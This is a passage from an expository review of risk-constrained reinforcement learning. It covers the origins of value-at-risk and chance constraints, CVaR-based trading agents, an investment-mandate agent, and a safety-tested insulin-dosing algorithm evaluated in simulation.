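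Jiang and colleagues cite a finance paper by Lucas and Klaassen for the name "value-at-risk". Their method adds the cost so far to the state and penalises runs that exceed the limit, and they cite reinforcement-learning papers for earlier uses of this kind of state. One of Jiang's coauthors, Pradeep Varakantham, had also co-written a paper on the same probability ten years earlier, in 2014. That paper, by Hou and colleagues, credited the underlying model to Yu, Lin and Yan (1998), so Varakantham already knew a source for the idea in decision theory. The citation of Lucas and Klaassen is therefore better evidence that Jiang and colleagues borrowed a term than that they borrowed a method.

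Crediting Yu, Lin and Yan also leaves open who came first. Defourny and colleagues trace the objective to Bouakiz and Kebir, who maximised the probability of exceeding a target in *Target-level criterion in Markov decision-processes* (1995). White's work on the subject dates from 1993.

Wu and Lin's paper appeared two years before Geibel's first paper on bounded risk, but the dates alone don't establish that it influenced him. Geibel and Wysotzki do not mention Wu and Lin in their 2005 review of related work, and they identify the tank problem from process control as the source of their chance constraint.

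Shared wording can be stronger evidence than a date. Geibel and Wysotzki write that the tank must stay within its limits with "a certain admissible chance of constraint violation". García and Fernández, who cite them repeatedly, introduce their own chance constraint with the same seven words. They probably took the phrase from Geibel and Wysotzki, who use it about runs, and applied it to a formula that makes sense only for uncertain models. Both papers also remark that even an optimal policy "may perform poorly in some cases", and both cite Coraluppi and Marcus (1999) and Heger there. García and Fernández may have taken the 1999 citation from the earlier paper along with the remark.

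The clearest evidence of borrowing from finance is in the definitions. Montenegro and colleagues state that they take their definitions of VaR and CVaR from Chow and colleagues and from Rockafellar and Uryasev's article, which was published in 2000 after a 1999 draft. They also repeat Chow and colleagues' advice that VaR suits problems with a well-defined failure state. Chow and colleagues use Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula in their algorithm for CVaR, so in that case both the name and the mathematics came from finance. Their algorithm for the chance constraint does not need the formula.

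Many authors knew both literatures. *Transition-based versus State-based Reward Functions for MDPs with Value-at-Risk* (2016) cites Wu and Lin, Altman, and Delage and Mannor, as well as a finance paper on choosing portfolios under a VaR constraint. This is good evidence that researchers had connected the two subjects by 2016, but it does not show which one first led the authors to the problem.

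## Reinforcement learning for investment and treatment

Banks limit VaR or expected shortfall, and doctors limit the dose to an organ or the time a patient's glucose stays low. Researchers who build learning systems for trading or treatment could adopt these limits directly. In published work, they more often limit other quantities, such as an average or the make-up of a portfolio, and they usually test on simulations or past prices.

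### A search that found little finance and less medicine

For *Modeling Risk in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Villalobos-Arias, Martin and colleagues searched six digital libraries for papers on safe or risk-sensitive reinforcement learning from January 2017 to August 2022. They found 418 and kept the 72 that took risk into account, proposed or extended a method, tested it in at least one experiment and appeared in an AI-related venue.

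The table counts papers by field and by approach, using García and Fernández's classification of methods. Some papers appear more than once. "Toy problems" are small test cases such as grid worlds. The last row adds up the counts for several techniques.

| Approach to risk | Toy problems | Engineering | Computer science | Economics | Medicine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constraint | 10 | 10 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
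| Weighted sum of return and risk | 8 | 6 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Exponential criterion | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Other criteria | 4 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Safer exploration | 13 | 15 | 8 | 2 | 0 |

Constraints were the most common approach overall, but no paper applied one to economics or medicine. In economics, the risk was nearly always a random change such as a price movement. Both medical risks concerned the variance of reward over time. Villalobos-Arias and colleagues had expected more work from both fields, where people have long modelled risk explicitly.

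The zeros are partly a result of the search, which covered only computer science, engineering and closely related areas because the researchers wanted to avoid the looser use of terms they saw in economics and finance papers. The search terms did not include "value-at-risk" or "chance constraint". The resulting list omits the insulin-dosing experiment in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*, which Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues published in *Science* in 2019, within the period covered. García and Fernández spread probability limits over four categories, so a percentile could also be recorded under "other criteria" or in a weighted sum.

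The mapping is better evidence about what safe-learning researchers test on. Robot control and grid worlds made up 104 of the 168 experiments. The researchers who did the mapping also estimated how likely each danger was to follow from an action that could cause it. They could do this for 143 dangers, all of which had a probability of at least 1 per cent, whereas a bank's 99 per cent VaR concerns losses with a probability of about 1 per cent.

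### The asset that the agent avoided

In an early experiment, Tamar, Di Castro and Mannor (2012, *Policy Gradients with Variance Related Risk Criteria*) used a variance-related risk measure that investors already knew to train an agent to divide money between two simulated assets. The liquid asset paid a fixed rate of interest, and the agent could sell it at any time. The illiquid asset paid a rate that switched between high and low, locked the money up for several periods and sometimes defaulted.

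They trained the agent with three goals. Maximising the mean reward gave a risky policy, which earned more than the policy that kept the variance below 20. Maximising the Sharpe ratio gave a policy that almost never bought the illiquid asset.

Tamar and colleagues called this result interesting and said it needed more research, but it probably follows from their formula, which divides the mean reward by its standard deviation without first subtracting the safe asset's return. Suppose the safe asset earns a certain 1 per cent and the risky one has a mean return of 5 per cent and a standard deviation of 10 per cent. With a share w in the risky asset, the ratio is (1 + 4w)/(10w). That is 0.5 if all the money is in the risky asset, 1.4 if a tenth is, and 10.4 if a hundredth is. The agent can therefore raise the ratio without limit by buying less and less of the risky asset. If the safe return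 is subtracted first, the ratio is 0.4 for every share. Roy's rule fails in the same way when the disaster level is below the riskless rate.

The researchers kept the ratio finite by making the agent buy the illiquid asset with at least a small probability. They suggested that other risk measures might be more prudent, and mentioned a percentile criterion as a possible extension.

*A Natural Actor-Critic Algorithm with Downside Risk Constraints* (2020) uses the same test problem but a different risk measure, which penalises only outcomes below a target, as Markowitz's semivariance does. As the agent's tolerance for risk rose, it earned more on average but its worst results became more extreme. These results also came from simulation, with 10,000 test runs for each setting.

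### Trading with CVaR

Some recent trading systems use CVaR. The agent in *FinRL-DeepSeek* (2025) trades stocks under a CVaR constraint, with a multiplier that sets the penalty for breaking it. The paper claims the first use of this method in stock trading. In another version of the agent, a language model scores each stock, and the score scales the agent's trades up or down by at most 10 per cent.

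However, its formula divides the average shortfall by 1 − α, with α = 0.05 for the worst 5 per cent. This means dividing by 0.95, but the mean of the worst 5 per cent requires dividing by 0.05. Taken literally, the formula limits the mean of the worst 95 per cent of outcomes, which is close to an ordinary average. This may be only a slip in notation.

*Multi periods mean-DCVaR optimization* (2026) trains a neural network to rebalance a portfolio 4, 12 or 52 times under a limit on DCVaR, a measure related to CVaR. The network met the limit in every configuration, and its expected final wealth was higher than that of simple strategies. Expected wealth is an average over many possible market paths, so an investor's actual final wealth may be higher or lower.

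A third system penalizes tail risk instead of limiting it. *Data-Driven Dynamic Portfolio Selection with Vine Copula Simulation and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) subtracts a CVaR penalty from each period's reward, and notes that this differs from using the CVaR of the total loss. For losses like those on the two independent loans described earlier, the per-period CVaRs would add up to about one and a half times the CVaR of the total loss.

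*Adversarially Robust Control of Conditional Value-at-Risk via Rockafellar-Uryasev Conformal Inference* (2026) provides the best example of a long record on historical data, although its method is not a learning agent. The method adjusts a single number, the share of money in risky assets, as results come in. The target was a CVaR of 0.01 at the 85 per cent level. Between 1991 and 2025, the realised CVaR over rolling 180-day windows stayed close to this target, rising modestly around the dot-com bubble, in the 2008 crisis and in the turbulence after 2020.

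The confidence level helps explain this success. The worst 15 per cent of a 180-day window is 27 days, which gives the method regular data about the tail. At the 99 per cent level, the tail of the same window would contain about two days.

### An agent with an investment mandate

Funds also have limits that are not based on percentiles. An investment mandate is a client's set of rules about what a fund may hold. *Internalizing Investment Mandates* (2026) trains an agent to follow such rules, most of which limit the share of money in different groups of assets. The paper tested the learned policy retrospectively on the period from January 2021 to May 2026, without the safety software.

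The agent broke the mandate on 4.8 per cent of trading days, or about 65 days. Its median breach was 4.6 percentage points of portfolio weight, compared with roughly 20 for agents trained without the rules.

The mandate also reduced tail losses, although it did not limit them directly. With it, the mean loss on the worst 5 per cent of days was about 1.66 per cent, compared with 2.73 and 3.08 per cent for two unconstrained agents. But the total return was also lower, at around 41 per cent, while the unconstrained agents earned between 92 and 116 per cent.

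Holding some cash would have reduced tail risk by as much without giving up more return. An investor with 54 per cent of the money in the riskier unconstrained portfolio and the rest in cash would have had the same CVaR. With daily rebalancing and no trading costs, this mix would have returned at least 42 per cent, even if the riskier portfolio was the one that earned 92 per cent.

A simple rule that started from equal weights and moved them into the permitted ranges never broke the mandate, returned 58.1 per cent and had a better risk-adjusted return than every constrained agent. An agent chooses its own portfolio weights, so software can check them before each trade and prevent breaches of the mandate. Software can't check a loss limit in the same way, because the loss depends on prices that nobody knows in advance.

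### An insulin algorithm that can decline to answer

Thomas and colleagues considered chance constraints, for which they cited Charnes and Cooper's 1959 paper. They objected that the user would need to know the probability distribution behind the data, which is often unavailable. Their alternative puts the probability on the learning algorithm itself. If D is the training data, a(D) the policy that the algorithm produces from it and g a measure of harm, they require

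P(g(a(D)) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ.

Only the data are random here. With δ = 0.05, at most 5 data sets in 100 may lead the algorithm to a harmful policy.

They tested the idea on insulin doses for people with type 1 diabetes. Before a meal, a bolus calculator recommends a dose of

(glucose − 108)/CF + carbohydrate/CR,

with glucose in mg/dL and carbohydrate in grams. CF and CR are settings that a doctor has to choose for each patient. For a glucose level of 180 and a meal with 60 grams of carbohydrate, CF = 12.5 and CR = 10 give 11.8 units. With CF = 10 and CR = 8.5, the dose is 14.3 units. In the simulations, the first pair was close to the best available, while the second often caused low glucose.

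The experiment assumed that a doctor had chosen a range of 10 to 15 for CF and 8.5 to 11 for CR. Each day used a random pair from this range. The algorithm then considered 27 smaller ranges, each a quarter of the size of the original:

1. For each candidate, it estimated the low-glucose score from the recorded days. Before a refinement that reduced noise, this estimate was simply the average over days when the settings fell inside the candidate's range.
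2. It calculated a cautious bound for each candidate and another for the doctor's range. Each of the 28 bounds could be wrong with probability 0.05/28, so that all would hold together with probability of at least 0.95.
3. It kept only the candidates whose bounds showed no increase in low glucose.
4. From these it chose the one with the best estimated overall control. If none remained, it returned "No Solution Found", and the patient stayed on the doctor's range.

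The patient was a computer model, one of ten adults in a simulator that the US Food and Drug Administration accepts in place of animal trials. The researchers repeated the experiment 200 times with different amounts of data. The algorithm sometimes found a new range with a month of data, often with about 75 days and always with roughly 180 days. It never chose a range that increased low glucose. An ordinary algorithm without the safety test often did when it had little data, even though its reward penalised low glucose.

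By about 75 days, however, the ordinary algorithm was also safe in at least 95 per cent of trials. The test therefore helped mainly in the first weeks, when it prevented changes that the data could not yet support.

### What the insulin guarantee covers

The constraint only prevents low glucose from getting worse, whereas the diabetes panel's limits are absolute. On the doctor's initial range, the simulated patient spent 1.02 per cent of the time at or below 70 mg/dL, well within the panel's limit of 4 per cent. The algorithm would have to reject a change that raised this to 1.5 per cent, however much it reduced high glucose. For a patient who started at 10 per cent, it could accept a change to 9 per cent.

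The constraint also applies to an average. Each day's score is the average squared distance of glucose below 108 mg/dL, divided by 1,623. Squaring makes deep lows count heavily, but enough good days can still offset a rare dangerous low. Suppose one treatment keeps glucose at 101 every day, while another keeps it at 108 on 99 days in 100 and at 51 on the other. Switching from the first treatment to the second lowers the average score from 0.030 to 0.020, so the second satisfies the constraint.

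A user could instead score a day as 1 if glucose reaches a dangerous level and 0 otherwise, so that the average becomes the probability of a dangerous day. Then, for at least 95 per cent of data sets, the new policy must not make dangerous days more likely.

When Thomas and colleagues replaced their squared score with the share of time that blood glucose was at or below 70 mg/dL, which is close to the measure diabetes specialists use, the algorithm needed more data. The new measure gives it less information, because the squared score also responds to mild dips, so more days contribute to the estimate. The algorithm still kept harmful choices well below 5 per cent.

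Another test constrained the time above 180 mg/dL instead. For this patient, every candidate either increased that time or worsened overall control. The algorithm correctly returned "No Solution Found" in every trial.

The guarantee is approximate because the bounds use Student's t-test, which assumes that the averages are normally distributed. It also covers only the policy that the algorithm returns. The algorithm has to learn from days with different settings, and the doctor's range included some dangerous ones. CR was between 8.5 and 9 on a fifth of the days, near the value that often caused low glucose in the simulations. A real patient would face that risk before the safety test applied.

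Thomas and colleagues wanted more realistic simulations, with exercise and with insulin still active from earlier doses, before the algorithm was used on patients. At least one study they cite, a 2010 trial of automated propofol anaesthesia, used reinforcement learning on human volunteers.

### The case for using these methods in regulated fields

Banks and hospitals already have to justify decisions to supervisors, clients or patients. Unlike a penalty built into the reward, a separate limit on risk gives them a number they can state in advance and check afterwards. In the insulin experiment, a doctor could define harm without knowing which settings cause it. If the algorithm finds nothing safe, a hospital can return to its existing treatment.

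Records can also help with accountability. *Multi-Agent Regime-Conditioned Diffusion (MARCD) for CVaR-Constrained Portfolio Decisions* (2025) describes a system that chooses portfolios with Rockafellar and Uryasev's method rather than reinforcement learning. The system keeps an audit trail from its estimate of market conditions to its trades, which the paper presents as important for compliance.

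Reinforcement learning can also forecast VaR itself. The forecasts in *Bridging Econometrics and AI* (2025) passed a standard test of VaR exceptions at the 5 and 1 per cent levels, while the conventional models used for comparison failed. A bank could evaluate such a system with its existing backtests. Passing a test is limited evidence, though, since Basel's test often fails to detect a model with twice the permitted rate of exceptions.

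### Thin tails and changing conditions

The first argument against chance constraints is the amount of data needed to check them. Estimating a violation probability of 1 per cent to within a tenth of its value takes about 9,900 independent runs. That is about 40 years of prices if each run is a trading day, and about 9,900 years if the limit applies to a year's total loss.

A simulator can produce that many runs, but the agent then learns the tail of the simulated distribution. In the thesis *Risk-sensitive Reinforcement Learning for Portfolio Allocation*, Sinha (2024) compared agents trained on simulated prices with agents trained on market data. A simulator provides thousands of separate episodes, while market history is one continuous episode. Sinha found a notable gap between the two settings and advised caution in moving from one to the other. Sinha also noted that traditional portfolio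 models suit regulators and clients because they are simple to explain, which puts neural networks at a disadvantage even when they perform well.

More historical data does not solve the problem if markets change. In *Tackling Decision Processes with Non-Cumulative Objectives using Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an agent that maximised the exact Sharpe ratio did much better in the training years than one that used the usual approximation. According to the paper, consistently better results can be expected only if over-fitting is solved. Over-fitting occurs when an agent learns chance patterns in past data that do not recur.

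These objections apply most strongly to limits on rare, large losses over long periods. The CVaR controller held its target through several crises because it used a loose confidence level and kept adjusting. The insulin algorithm needed only a few months because each day gave it a new observation of the same simulated patient.

The 95 per cent guarantee assumes that future days resemble the recorded ones, but a real patient may fall ill, lose weight or take up running. Thomas and colleagues list even slight departures from this assumption as an open problem. A doctor could repeat the safety test on recent days only, but with less data the algorithm would more often return no solution.
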